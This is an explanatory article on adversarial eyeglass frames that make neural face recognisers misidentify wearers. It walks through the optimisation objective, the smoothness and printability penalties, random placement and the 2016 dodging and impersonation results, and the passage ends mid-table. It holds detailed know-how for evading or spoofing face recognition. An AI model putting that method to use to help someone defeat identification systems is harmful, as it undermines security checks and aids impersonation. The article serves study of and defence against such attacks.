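# Adversarial eyeglass frames against face recognition

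## Face recognition and the disguises known before 2016

Adversarial eyeglass frames are printed with a computed colour pattern that makes a face-recognition system misidentify the wearer as someone else. Mahmood Sharif, Sruti Bhagavatula and Lujo Bauer of Carnegie Mellon University and Michael Reiter of the University of North Carolina introduced them in 2016. The frames targeted neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps, and a computer tunes its settings, called weights, on example images until it gives the right answers. *Accessorize to a Crime*, the paper that introduced the frames, applied a 2013 discovery about such networks to the older goal of walking past a camera and being misidentified or not identified at all.

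### From photograph to name

A recogniser first detects a face in the picture and cuts it out. To align the cut-out, it locates a few landmarks, such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth, then rotates, shifts and scales the image so that the landmarks always sit in the same places. A pair of glasses therefore lands on roughly the same pixels in every picture, which helps anyone who wants to print a pattern on it. The aligned face goes into the network, and a decision rule turns the network's output into an answer.

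Face recognition keeps very little of the original image. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (da Hora, 2026), a critique of this reduction, gives the sizes for a present-day system. A surveillance scene of about 2 million pixel values shrinks to an aligned face of 12,544 pixels, then to 512 numbers, and finally to a single similarity score.

Face recognisers differ in what they output. A closed-set classifier gives each person on a fixed list a probability and picks the highest. It has no entry for "stranger", so it gives a person who is not on the list the name of someone who is. Testing whether glasses can hide someone from it therefore makes sense only if that person is on the list. Sharif and colleagues attacked recognisers of this type, starting from a 39-layer network by Parkhi, Vedaldi and Zisserman that covered 2,622 celebrities.

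An embedding model converts a photograph of a face into a vector, a list of numbers that acts as the face's coordinates. Training moves the vectors for one person's photographs closer together and those for different people further apart. The US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) calls this vector a "template". To enrol a new person, the operator stores another vector without changing the network. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models*, Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2021) distinguish two tasks the system can then perform. In verification, it compares two faces and decides whether they belong to the same person, as a phone does when it unlocks. In identification, it searches a gallery for the closest match.

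Both designs usually have an acceptance threshold, a probability or similarity that a match must exceed before the system accepts it. *FaceNet* (2015), an embedding model by Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, counts two faces as the same person if the squared distance between their vectors is at most a threshold d. Raising d increases both the validation rate, which is the share of same-person pairs that pass this test, and the false accept rate, which is the share of different-person pairs that pass it.

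Sharif and colleagues faced the same trade-off when setting probability thresholds. For a classifier of ten people, a threshold of 0.85 rejected every "zero-effort" impostor, meaning someone who makes no attempt to deceive, and accepted 92.31% of genuine images. For a classifier of 143 people, they chose 0.90, which accepted 92.01% of genuine images and 0.4% of impostors. When they tried to reduce impostor acceptance to zero, genuine acceptance fell to 41.42%, and they judged the system unusable.

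A threshold that suits good photographs can also fail badly on poor ones. In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) set a threshold using clean mugshots, then blurred the search images or cut their resolution, at worst to 14 by 14 pixels. As quality fell, the system still rejected nearly all strangers, but the share of enrolled people it recognised as enrolled dropped below 2%. Any trial of a disguise therefore needs photographs of the same person under the same conditions without the disguise, because a system that fails to recognise someone in odd glasses may be failing because of poor image quality.

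### Dodging, impersonation and what the attacker knows

In 2016, Sharif and colleagues described two goals for the wearer. In dodging, the wearer wants the system to recognise them as anyone other than themselves. In impersonation, the wearer wants it to recognise them as a specific other person, the target. Unlocking a stranger's laptop requires impersonation. So does making surveillance systems in distant cities report the same person at the same moment, one of the uses the researchers imagined. Dodging is enough to keep the wearer's name out of a shop's records.

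Impersonation is harder than dodging, mostly because fewer outcomes count as success. If a system chooses among 2,622 celebrities, a dodger on the list succeeds with any of the 2,621 wrong names, while an impersonator needs one particular name. Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition*, give this as the general reason why untargeted attacks are easier. With an embedding model, a dodger can move away from their own stored vector in any direction, while an impersonator has to get close to one particular vector. An acceptance threshold widens the difference in difficulty, because the target's name must then score above the threshold as well as rank first.

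The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the goal. A white-box attacker knows the network's structure and weights, while a black-box attacker knows neither and can at most send the system images and see its output. That output may be limited. Face++, a commercial service that Sharif and colleagues also tried, returned only the three most likely names with confidence scores, and its makers did not explain precisely what the scores meant. In both cases, Sharif and colleagues assumed in 2016 that the attacker acts after training has finished and can change only what the camera sees. They excluded attacks that insert bad examples into the training data.

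### Adversarial examples

White-box access is valuable because it lets the attacker compute the gradient. Suppose a network assigns a photograph the correct name with probability 0.9. Brightening one pixel slightly would raise or lower that probability a little. The gradient is the full list of these effects, with one number for every pixel and colour channel. The 2016 networks took colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, so the gradient for one image has 150,528 numbers. A single backward calculation through the network, the same one used to train it, produces the entire list, so the attacker doesn't have to test the pixels one at a time.

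Gradient descent uses the gradient to reduce a chosen quantity. It changes every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the quantity, recomputes the gradient and repeats. If r is the total change so far, g is the gradient and α is a small positive step size, each round replaces r with r − αg. The method can get stuck in a solution that is not the best one, but in practice it often finds solutions that are good enough.

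Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used optimisation of this sort to look for the smallest change to an image that would switch a network's classification. The changes were so small that people could hardly see them. They altered varied photographs until AlexNet, an image classifier, labelled every one an ostrich. The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The researchers named such pictures adversarial examples.

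Sharif and colleagues write the search as a problem of finding the r that minimises

|f(x + r) − h_t| + κ|r|

while every pixel of x + r stays between 0 and 1. The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the original image, as a list of pixel values.
- r is the perturbation, a list of the same length with the amount to add to each pixel. Only r changes during the search.
- f(x + r) is the network's output for the altered image: N probabilities, one for each of the N people on its list.
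- h_t is the output the attacker would like to see, with a 1 in the target's place and a 0 everywhere else (a "one-hot" vector).
- The bars | · | measure the length of a vector, usually the Euclidean length: square the entries, add them up and take the root.
- κ, the Greek letter kappa, is a constant that sets the price of a visible change.

If a network recognizes three people, with the attacker first on the list and the target second, h_t is (0, 1, 0). Before the attack the output might be (0.90, 0.06, 0.04), which makes the first term about 1.30. If some r moves the output to (0.05, 0.93, 0.02), the first term drops to about 0.09. The second term grows with the size of r, so it penalizes large changes. A larger κ leads the search to fainter changes that are less likely to work. The limits of 0 and 1 rule out pixels darker than black or brighter than white.

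This formula restates one from Szegedy and colleagues, who wanted the shortest r that makes the network output a chosen label l. Solving that problem exactly was too hard, so they minimised c|r| + loss_f(x + r, l) instead, where loss_f is the network f's penalty for wrong answers, and searched for a weight c at which the label came out as l. Both versions have one term for fooling the network and one for keeping the change small.

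In their tests on handwritten digits, random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, whereas far fainter adversarial changes reduced accuracy to zero. The direction of a change therefore matters much more than its size. The adversarial changes also worked in part on networks that had not been used to compute them, an effect known as transfer. Examples computed on one small network fooled a second, smaller one 20.3% of the time, and examples computed on the second fooled the first 6.6% of the time. Stronger random noise fooled neither. Because of transfer, a black-box attacker, who cannot inspect the target network, can compute a pattern on their own network and hope that it also fools the target.

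All of this took place inside image files, where the attacker could set each pixel, which a person in front of a camera cannot do.

### Makeup, lamps and masks

People had already been changing their appearance to defeat cameras for some years, mostly by attacking the detection step, because software that finds no face has nothing to recognise. The usual detector at the time was the Viola-Jones method. It slides a window across the picture and compares the average brightness of neighbouring rectangles, expecting, for example, the area around the eyes to be darker than the area around the nose. These comparisons are arranged in stages, and the detector rejects a window that fails any stage.

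Adam Harvey's *CV Dazzle* used makeup and hair to prevent face detection. Harvey began the project in 2010 as a master's thesis at New York University and named it after the "dazzle" paint on First World War ships. The designs put light colours where the detector relied on dark ones, partly covered the bridge of the nose and broke the symmetry of the face. Harvey tested photographs of five looks against four detection profiles in OpenCV, a free software library. Only one of the twenty combinations produced a detection, the first look with the profile for faces seen from the side.

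Harvey openly acknowledges the looks' considerable limits. They worked on still images, in suitable lighting, against one detector, which fell out of use between about 2013 and 2016. Since 2016, Harvey has advised against using the first five looks. Two looks from 2020 target newer networks. The looks were also meant to stay visible to people, and Sharif and colleagues objected that such bold face paint attracts attention. They also describe Harvey's method as manual observation of the detector. This slightly understates it, since Harvey used a genetic algorithm, a trial-and-error search modelled on evolution, to find out which faces the detector responded to most.

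Makeup had also been used against face recognition itself. Sharif and colleagues review work by Feng and Prabhakaran, who divided the face into seven parts and found the ones that deviated most from the average face. They showed that covering or painting those parts could stop older recognisers from identifying a person. Their method could not make a recogniser mistake that person for a chosen target.

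Yamada, Gohshi and Echizen (2013), in *Privacy Visor*, wanted a disguise that would not get in the way of conversation. People see light with wavelengths up to about 780 nanometres, while camera sensors respond up to about 1,100, so they fixed eleven small lamps that shine at 870 nanometres to a pair of goggles. The lamps sat around the eyes and nose, where their light would fill in the dark areas that the Viola-Jones detector relied on. Ten participants wore the goggles in a dimly lit room, at distances from 1 to 20 metres and at angles up to 20 degrees. The detector found no face at any distance with the lamps on, but found every face seen from the front at less than 16 metres when they were off.

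The result is clean, but it covers only one camera and one detector. The goggles also needed a battery pack, and they could only hide the wearer's face from detection, not make the wearer pass for someone else. A second paper by Yamada, Gohshi and Echizen, *Privacy Visor* (2013), used materials that absorb and reflect light instead, because they need no power. Sharif and colleagues call the light-emitting glasses neither inconspicuous nor deniable. Yamada and colleagues would presumably disagree, since bystanders cannot see the light. But anyone watching the camera's feed sees bright spots all over the wearer's face, and battery-powered lamps are hard to explain away.

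Printed masks did allow impersonation. In *Spoofing in 2D Face Recognition with 3D Masks and Anti-spoofing with Kinect*, Erdogmus and Marcel (2013) ordered life-size resin masks of 17 people from a commercial website, using one frontal and two side photographs of each person. The masks had holes at the eyes and nostrils, and one person wore all of them in front of a camera. For the five people set aside for testing, a pre-deep-learning recogniser accepted 65.70% of the mask attempts, compared with 1.06% of attempts by ordinary impostors.

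Masks could be detected because resin does not look like skin. Erdogmus and Marcel trained a check on fine surface texture that told masks from real faces with an average error of 0.95% on colour images. Sharif and colleagues credit "liveness detection", which looks for signs of a living face, with stopping most such attacks. Erdogmus and Marcel were less hopeful about checks for blinking or lip movement, because a mask with openings can show the wearer's own movements. A human guard can also notice a person in a resin mask.

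### What the 2016 authors asked of a disguise

Adversarial examples were nearly invisible but existed only as digital files, while masks and makeup could be worn but were obvious to onlookers. Sharif and colleagues required their attack to be both physically wearable and inconspicuous.

"Accessorize to a Crime" (2016) required attacks to be physically realizable, meaning that attackers can change only their own appearance and cannot edit the camera's image. They may also have no control over the lighting, distance or angle. A pattern that depends on exact pixel values is useless under these conditions, because printing and photographing it alters those values.

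The second, inconspicuousness, means that neither people at the scene nor people watching the camera feed should notice an attack. The disguise can be visible as long as it looks natural. One reason for this requirement is that defenders ought to study attacks that survive casual inspection first. The other is "plausible deniability". A shopper trying to avoid face recognition in stores could blame a misidentification on a system error, but someone wearing a resin mask could not.

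Eyeglasses suited both requirements, because people wear them anyway and the fronts can be printed in colours chosen by a computer. Bystanders might still notice the printed frames. Sharif and colleagues conceded that inconspicuousness is subjective and that only studies with human observers could measure it properly, and they left those studies for later.

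## 2016: computing the colours of a printed frame

Sharif and colleagues began with the easy case, in which the attacker can edit every pixel of the face in an image file. They drew 20 celebrities at random from the 2,622-name network for dodging and 20 for impersonation, and used three photographs of each. Every attempt succeeded, meaning that the network ranked a wrong name first (for impersonation, the target's name), with no acceptance threshold. The pixels over the face changed by only 1.7 on average, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255, with a standard deviation of 0.93.

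### From the whole face to a frame

Nobody can wear a change like that. Makeup cannot shift each point of the skin by a chosen amount of less than 1% of the colour scale, and the change has no visible structure that a makeup artist could copy. Printing is also too imprecise. When Sharif and colleagues printed a perturbation and scanned it back in, the mean colour error was 22.9 per pixel, about 13 times the size of the perturbation, with a standard deviation of 38.22.

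That comparison makes the problem look a little worse than it is. Random errors do much less harm than computed ones of the same size, as Szegedy and colleagues had found with handwritten digits, so a faint pattern can sometimes survive a coarse printer. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* by Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) reports that Kurakin and colleagues printed whole adversarial images, photographed them with a phone and still fooled an image classifier. But they printed on flat paper, and a face isn't flat.

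Sharif and colleagues therefore moved the pattern to the front of a pair of glasses, which a printer can make. They chose what the eyewear trade calls "geek" frames because a digital model was easy to get. The frame covers about 6.5% of an aligned photograph, similar to the real glasses the researchers tried. This is about 3,260 of the 50,176 pixels, so the attacker can set about 9,800 colour values instead of 150,528.

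The frame can be any colour within that outline, because people expect to see a frame and its colours need not resemble the skin underneath. Sharif and colleagues therefore dropped the term κ|r|, which had kept earlier perturbations faint. Komkov and Petiushko (2019), whose *ADVHAT* describes an attack with a paper sticker on a hat, class the glasses among attacks that limit how many pixels change but not how much each one changes.

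The notation x + r is loose here. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018) explain in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* that they use a mask to replace the pixels inside the outline of the glasses with the values of r, leaving the rest of the photograph unchanged. So r holds the frame's own colours, which don't depend on the wearer's skin colour.

The freedom of colour matters a great deal. In the same paper they tested frames whose colour values had to stay within 0.12 of a solid starting colour, on a scale from 0 to 1. Dodging in image files then succeeded in 37% to 85% of attempts, depending on the network, compared with 100% for the unrestricted 2016 attack. (Success also required the wearer's own probability to fall below 0.01, and the restricted version ran for 100 iterations instead of 300.)

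### A loss for each goal

Gradient descent needs a single number to lower. Sharif and colleagues took theirs from Parkhi, Vedaldi and Zisserman, who had used a quantity called softmaxloss to measure how wrong a classification is:

softmaxloss(f(x), c) = −log( exp(f_c) / (exp(f_1) + exp(f_2) + … + exp(f_N)) )

Here f_c is the network's output for person c, exp(·) is e raised to the power in brackets, N is the number of people on the list, and the logarithm is natural. The fraction, called the softmax, turns any list of N numbers into N positive shares that add up to 1.

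For impersonation, the attacker looks for the frame colours r that minimise softmaxloss(f(x + r), c_t), where c_t is the target. The loss is close to 0 when the network gives the target a probability near 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0.

For dodging, the attacker minimises −softmaxloss(f(x + r), c_x), where c_x is the wearer. This lowers the wearer's probability without specifying which other person should rank first. If the wearer's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.05, the loss rises from 0.11 to 3.00, so the minimised quantity falls from −0.11 to −3.00.

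The loss formula in the 2016 paper mistakenly applies a softmax twice. Sharif and colleagues define f(x) as a vector of probabilities, which the network has already produced with a softmax, and the formula then applies another. Suppose a recogniser with three people on its list assigns probabilities of 0.90 to the wearer, 0.06 to the target and 0.04 to the third person. The intended loss is −log 0.06, or 2.81. If the frame raises the target's probability to 0.93, with 0.05 for the wearer and 0.02 for the third person, the loss drops to 0.07. With the second softmax, the same change lowers the loss only from 1.46 to 0.60. However long the list, the loss with the second softmax varies by at most 1. For the 2,622-name network, it would range from 6.87 to 7.87.

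The squeezed range matters more because using probabilities also makes the gradient nearly vanish at the start of the attack, when the network is sure of the wearer and the attacker needs the gradient. For the loss to work as intended, f must denote the logits, the raw scores that the network computes just before its own softmax. Suppose the logits are 8 for the wearer, 2 for the target and 0 for the third person, which gives the wearer a probability of 0.997. A small rise in the target's logit then lowers the loss by almost the same amount if the formula uses logits, but by only 0.0034 times that amount if it uses probabilities.

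The older measure, |f(x + r) − h_t|, is the distance between the network's output and the desired output. It has the same weakness, with a factor of 0.0035 in this example. That may be a reason to prefer softmaxloss, though Sharif and colleagues say only that they were following Parkhi and colleagues.

Sharif's 2019 doctoral thesis, *Practical Inference-Time Attacks Against Machine-Learning Systems and a Defense Against Them*, keeps f as a vector of probabilities and writes the loss as the negative logarithm of the probability for person c, with no second softmax. This equals the 2016 formula applied to logits, so the 2016 error was probably in the notation, not the computation.

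### One pattern for many photographs

The search starts from a frame in a solid colour, such as yellow. In each iteration, the computer pastes the frame onto the wearer's photograph and takes one step of gradient descent, changing only the frame's pixels. According to Sharif and colleagues, who reran the 2016 attack for their 2018 comparison, each step ends by clipping the colours to the range from 0 to 1. The search stops after 300 iterations because further iterations brought little improvement.

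A pattern computed this way fits one photograph, and no wearer will ever reproduce that photograph exactly. A slightly different expression or tilt of the head changes the pixel values around the frame and with them the network's response. So Sharif and colleagues collected a set X of photographs of each wearer without the frames and searched for a single r that lowers the sum of the losses over all of them:

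Σ softmaxloss(f(x + r), c_t), summed over every x in X

Because the gradients are summed over the set of photographs, only colour changes that help in most of them build up over the iterations. If a redder pixel at the left hinge helps in one photograph and hurts equally in another, the two gradients cancel and the pixel keeps its colour.

The researchers took 30 to 50 pictures of a wearer per session, in a room without exterior windows. The wearer stood at a fixed distance from the camera, kept a neutral expression and moved their head slightly. Using these pictures therefore made the pattern robust to small head movements but to few other changes.

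The photographs show the wearer's face without the frames, so they do not show how real glasses shift on the nose. Sharif and colleagues therefore moved the frame at random in every iteration before pasting it on, by up to three pixels horizontally or vertically and up to four degrees of rotation. Three pixels is a little over 1% of the image's width. Rotation can move the outer parts of the frame further, since four degrees moves a point 80 pixels from the centre of rotation by 5.6 pixels. One-pixel-wide stripes that work only in one exact position cannot develop, because they land on different parts of the face each time.

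These movements stay within the plane of the picture, so they do not imitate the perspective of a turned head. The objective also does not account for lighting. In 2018, Sharif and colleagues mentioned informal trials in which the 2016 method performed poorly when the brightness of the room varied.

### Smooth enough for a camera

Left alone, the search tends to produce speckle. A camera cannot record extreme differences between neighbouring pixels accurately, so part of the pattern would be lost on the way to the network. Speckle also looks odd on a pair of glasses, whereas natural images consist mostly of patches in which colour changes gradually. Sharif and colleagues therefore added a penalty called total variation (TV), citing work by Mahendran and Vedaldi on reconstructing images from a network's internal representations:

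TV(r) = Σ √( (r(i, j) − r(i+1, j))² + (r(i, j) − r(i, j+1))² )

Here r(i, j) is the colour value in row i and column j. For each pixel, the formula squares the differences from the pixel below and the pixel to the right, adds the two squares and takes the square root. It then sums the results over all pixels.

A smooth patch of two by two pixels in a single colour channel might have values of 0.50 and 0.52 in the top row and 0.51 and 0.53 in the bottom row. The top-left pixel differs by 0.01 from the one below and by 0.02 from the one to its right, so it contributes √0.0005, or about 0.022. The top-right pixel has only a neighbour below it and contributes 0.01. The bottom-left pixel has only a neighbour to its right and contributes 0.02. The last pixel has neither and contributes nothing, so the total is 0.052. In a noisy patch with 0.1 and 0.9 on top and 0.9 and 0.1 below, the three contributions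 are 1.13, 0.80 and 0.80. They add up to 2.73, a penalty about 52 times as large as the smooth patch's.

Total variation (TV) depends on how much a colour changes, not how abruptly. Along a single row, a jump from 0 to 1 between two neighbouring pixels adds 1 to the penalty, and so does a climb from 0 to 1 in ten steps of 0.1. The penalty therefore removes speckle but allows a clean edge between two flat areas.

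Leaving out the square root changes this. Cohen and Sharif did so in *Accessorize in the Dark*, which adapted the glasses to near-infrared cameras. They describe their choice as following earlier work, although both the 2016 paper and Sharif's thesis include the root. Without it, the jump still adds 1 to the total but the ten-step climb adds only 0.1, so the search also favours softer edges.

Participants in the 2018 user study could still tell smooth patterns like these from real frame designs.

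### Colours a printer can produce

A screen colour is a triplet of red, green and blue values between 0 and 1. Printers can reproduce only some of these triplets, a range known as the printer's gamut, and the search has no reason to stay inside it. Sharif and colleagues added a second penalty for this, the non-printability score (NPS). If P is a set of colours that the printer can produce, the score of a pixel p̂ is the product of its distances to all of them:

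NPS(p̂) = the product of |p̂ − p| over every colour p in P

A frame's score is the sum of its pixels' scores. Suppose, for example, that the only printable colours are a near-black (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), a near-white (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) and a red (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and that the distance between colours is Euclidean.

| Pixel | Distance to near-black | Distance to near-white | Distance to red | NPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
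| Slightly bluish red (0.80, 0.10, 0.12) | 0.70 | 1.12 | 0.02 | 0.016 |
| Pure green (0, 1, 0) | 0.91 | 1.28 | 1.21 | 1.41 |

The two pixels together score 1.42, and nearly all of that comes from the green one. The red pixel is far from black and from white, but because the score is a product of distances, one close colour is enough to bring it near zero, and an exact match makes it zero. This is sensible because a colour only has to match one printable colour to be printable.

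To find out which colours their printer could reproduce, Sharif and colleagues printed a palette covering a fifth of the colour space in even steps and photographed it. The photograph contained more than 10,000 different colour triplets. With some 3,260 pixels in the frame, computing the score would have taken over 32 million distance calculations in every iteration. They therefore reduced the set to 30 colours, chosen so that their distances from the complete set varied as little as possible. This cut the number of calculations to about 98,000, and they report that the smaller set worked well in practice.

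Because the score is a product of thirty distances, it penalises extreme colours heavily and hardly separates printable from unprintable colours in the middle of the colour space. No colour is further than 0.87 from mid-grey (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), so all thirty factors for a mid-grey pixel are below 1 and their product is at most about 0.013, whether or not the printer can produce that grey. A pixel in a far corner of the space, at an average distance of 1.2 from the palette, could score above 200.

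This is cruder than the definition suggests, but its effect is probably in the right direction. When Cohen and Sharif printed greys from 0 to 255 and photographed them in near-infrared light, their printer and camera could reproduce only values from 40 to 180, losing the extremes.

Even a colour within the printer's gamut may print differently from the colour specified in the file. Sharif and colleagues therefore built a map m from specified colours to printed colours. After the search, they replaced each colour p in the pattern with the colour p̃ that minimises the error |p − m(p̃)|.

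Suppose a request for a red value of 0.60 prints as 0.50, and a request for 0.70 prints as 0.60. To get 0.60 on paper, the attacker requests 0.70. The attacker uses the map to make these corrections to the finished pattern before printing it. No correction can produce a bright green that the printer cannot print, so the attacker also uses NPS during the search to steer the pattern away from such colours.

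### The whole objective and its cost

For the frames that people actually wore, Sharif and colleagues minimised everything at once. For impersonation, the quantity is

Σ softmaxloss(f(x + r), c_t) + κ1·TV(r) + κ2·NPS(r)

with the first sum again over all photographs in X. (The printed version leaves out the f, another slip.) For dodging, −softmaxloss(f(x + r), c_x) takes the place of the first term. The constants κ1 and κ2 set the price of roughness and of unprintable colours, and they were 0.15 and 0.25. Each run took so long that Sharif and colleagues could not explore many values, and they claim no more for these two than that they worked.

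As a rough example, with 30 photographs and a target probability of 0.06 in each, the first term starts at about 84. If each of the 3,260 frame pixels contributes 0.05 to TV, the frame is fairly smooth and the second term adds about 24. At 0.5 per pixel, it adds about 245 and outweighs the other terms. The balance also depends on the number of photographs, because the first term grows with each one while the two penalties do not. Reusing the weights 0.15 and 0.25 with a single photograph would therefore produce a smoother and weaker pattern.

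Sharif and colleagues report no trial of a worn frame with one term removed. The combination worked, since all three wearers could dodge recognition, but the results don't show how much TV, NPS or the random placement contributed.

The main resource the method needed was computing time. Every iteration requires a forward and a backward pass through the network for every photograph, so the time grows with the number of photographs multiplied by the number of connections in the network. The smallest network had about 386 million connections. With about 30 photographs, one iteration took 52.72 seconds on a MacBook Pro with a 2.2 GHz Intel i7 processor and 16 GB of memory, and 300 iterations took up to 4.39 hours. With 50 photographs, 300 iterations would have taken a little over seven hours.

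Each pattern is designed for one wearer, one network and one goal. The three wearers each needed four designs, one for dodging and one for impersonation against each of two networks. The twelve designs add up to roughly 50 hours of computing on a laptop. The method assumes white-box access to the networks.

Sharif and colleagues printed the front of the frame on glossy photo paper with an ordinary inkjet printer, an Epson XP-830, at a cost of about $0.22 per print. They then cut it out and fixed it to a real pair of glasses.

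### What later attacks kept

Random placement has been the most widely adopted idea. Athalye and colleagues generalised it into a method called expectation over transformation, in which the attacker lowers the average loss over a range of random changes to the picture. Wang and colleagues list ranges in common use, which include rotations of up to 15 degrees, scaling from 0.25 to 1.25 times the original size, and changes in brightness, contrast and noise. The 2016 ranges of three pixels and four degrees were smaller, but glasses do not move far on a face. When Cohen and Sharif applied the general method to glasses, they used even smaller movements, up to two pixels and two degrees, and added slight scaling and colour noise.

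In the survey's table of 38 physical attacks on image recognition, 18 use expectation over transformation, five use TV and only the 2016 glasses use NPS. The table probably undercounts NPS, because Komkov and Petiushko say an attack on road-sign recognition used it, while the survey doesn't list it for any attack of that kind. Both penalties were also popular in attacks on object detectors, which are networks that find and label things in a scene. Komkov and Petiushko mention attacks on detectors of stop signs and of people that combined TV and NPS with random transformations.

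Total variation (TV) has changed little since 2016. Komkov and Petiushko used the 2016 formula unchanged for their hat sticker but lowered its weight from 0.15 to 0.0001, which makes sense because the sticker has 360,000 pixels and the main term is a single similarity of at most 1.

Later papers kept the name NPS but generally not its formula. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), another survey, credits Sharif and colleagues with a score that uses the squared distance from each pixel to the nearest printable colour, whereas the 2016 paper multiplies together the pixel's distances to all the printable colours. *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks* (2020), which studies printed patches that disrupt a network's depth estimates, also uses the nearest colour, but measures the distance by adding up the absolute differences in red, green and blue.

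The change is an improvement. By ordinary distance to the nearest colour, the bluish red in the table above would score 0.02 and the pure green 0.91, and a mid-grey pixel would no longer get a low score just for being in the middle of the colour range. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) still combined the two penalties, for patches aimed at cameras in unstaffed shops. Its NPS formula has neither a product nor a minimum, so it is unclear which printable colour each pixel is compared with.

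In later work with two different teams, Sharif moved away from the original score. In 2018, Sharif and colleagues used a neural network to draw the frames. They printed an image containing all 16.8 million screen colours, photographed it and computed the convex hull of the captured colours, which is the smallest solid without dents that contains them all. Before training the network on their collection of real frame designs, they moved each colour in the designs to the nearest point in that solid.

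Cohen and Sharif kept the name NPS but gave it a new formula for greyscale. A pixel value between 40 and 180 has no penalty, and a value outside that range has a penalty equal to its distance from the nearer limit, so 30 has a penalty of 10 and 200 has a penalty of 20. Unlike the earlier product formula, this one gives no penalty to any colour that the printer can make.

Komkov and Petiushko dropped NPS because it made no difference in their experiments. They tested only a sticker on a hat and one printing process, so NPS may still matter for glasses, but their result is the most direct evidence that it is unnecessary.

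Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, instead made the printer's limits binding. To design vehicle-roof decals that would fool networks analysing aerial images, they printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and restricted the search to the measured range. They kept NPS only so that others could compare figures, objecting that it relies on a fixed reference palette rather than a measurement of the printer in use. That may be a fair criticism of some who borrowed the score, but Sharif and colleagues did photograph a palette from their own printer.

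Shrestha and colleagues then compared decals limited to printable colours with decals free to use an even spread of all screen colours, keeping every other setting the same. In simulated images, the printable decals did better against three of six networks that outline vehicles from a fixed list of categories, and worse against two of four object detectors. In a trial with printed decals, the researchers detected no effect, but the trial was too small to rule out one as large as predicted from the simulation.

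## 2016: what the first wearers achieved

Sharif and colleagues tested their frames on three closed-set classifiers. They attacked all three by pasting frames into image files, and attacked two by wearing printed frames in front of a camera.

### Three networks with a common core

The largest network was built by Parkhi, Vedaldi and Zisserman, who trained it on about 2.6 million photographs, roughly 1,000 for each of 2,622 celebrities. It reached 98.95% accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a benchmark of photographs taken under uncontrolled conditions. It was unsuitable for a physical trial because none of the celebrities was available to wear the glasses. The network was not trained to identify anyone else, so other wearers would have "dodged" it without a disguise. Impersonation would also have been too easy, because the pattern would not have had to override a correct identification.

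The researchers therefore trained two more networks that included them. One covers ten people: Sharif, Bhagavatula, Bauer, two other researchers from their lab, and the actors Aaron Eckhart, Brad Pitt, Clive Owen, Drew Barrymore and Milla Jovovich. The other covers 143 people: the same first three and 140 celebrities from PubFig, a collection of photographs of public figures.

They had only about 40 photographs of each person, far too few to train 39 layers from scratch, so they used transfer learning, which reuses most of a trained network for a new task. They copied the first 37 layers of the celebrity network and kept their weights fixed. These layers turn a face into a list of features (4,096 of them, according to Sharif and colleagues in 2018). They then added one new layer, which computes a score for each person as a weighted sum of the features, and a softmax, which turns the scores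 into probabilities. Training changed only the new layer's weights, about 41,000 for ten people, compared with some 269 million in the whole celebrity network. The ten-person network correctly identified 97.43% of the photographs kept out of its training, and the 143-person network 96.75%.

The 2016 description of the new layer seems to contain another mistake. It includes a sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, just before the softmax. With ten people, such a network could produce a probability of at most e/(e + 9), or about 0.23, yet the researchers report average probabilities above 0.85. Sharif's thesis, *Practical Inference-Time Attacks*, describes the same networks without the sigmoid.

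The three networks share 37 layers, so fooling all of them is weaker evidence than fooling three unrelated recognisers would be. If those layers respond too strongly to colours around the eyes, all three networks have that weakness.

### Frames pasted into image files

For the digital tests, Sharif and colleagues picked 20 people at random from each of the two longer lists and used all ten on the shortest. They attacked three photographs of each person and chose the impersonation targets at random. As in the whole-face test, they applied no acceptance threshold.

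Dodging worked in every attempt against all three networks. Impersonation worked in every attempt against the ten-person and 143-person networks, and in 55 out of 60 attempts (91.67%) against the 2,622-person network. In one example, the network recognised Reese Witherspoon in a photograph with probability 1, but identified her as Russell Crowe after a pair of frames was pasted onto the image.

The researchers suspect that the five failures were related to the number of people the system could recognize, which was 2,622. With that many people, the system may classify images that fall between the wearer's face and the target's as several other people, and the search has to get past all of them. The results fit this explanation, but five failures are limited evidence.

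The lack of a threshold probably did not inflate these results much. When Sharif and colleagues repeated the digital test for their 2018 paper, they counted an impersonation only if the target's probability exceeded 0.92. The 2016 attack still succeeded in 88% to 100% of attempts, depending on which of four newly trained networks they attacked.

An image file is the easiest setting for an attack. The pattern only had to fool the network, so the search did not penalise roughness or unprintable colours, and every computed colour reached the network unchanged. Sharif and colleagues treated the digital tests as a minimum requirement, since an attacker who fails there is unlikely to succeed with a printed pattern and a camera.

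They also adapted the method to hide faces from the Viola-Jones detector, again only in image files. Altering the pixels of the face hid it in 19 of 20 celebrity photographs, but the mean change per pixel, summed over the three colour channels, was 16.06, which was noticeable. When they first pasted in accessories such as glasses, a blond wig and a winter hat, all 20 faces escaped detection and the mean change fell to 3.01.

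### Three people in printed frames

Bauer, Bhagavatula and Sharif wore the printed frames themselves. Reiter lived too far away to take part. Each wearer was photographed with a Canon T4i camera in five sessions of 30 to 50 pictures, under the controlled indoor conditions described above.

The pictures from the first session, taken without frames, also served as a baseline. Both networks identified all three people correctly in every picture, with a mean probability above 0.85. In each of the other four sessions, the participants wore one of their four designs. The researchers again chose the targets at random.

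| Network | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation target | Impersonation, no threshold | Impersonation, with threshold | Target's mean probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | Bauer | 100.00% | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% | 0.78 |
| 10 people | Bhagavatula | 97.22% | Sharif | 88.00% | 75.00% | 0.75 |
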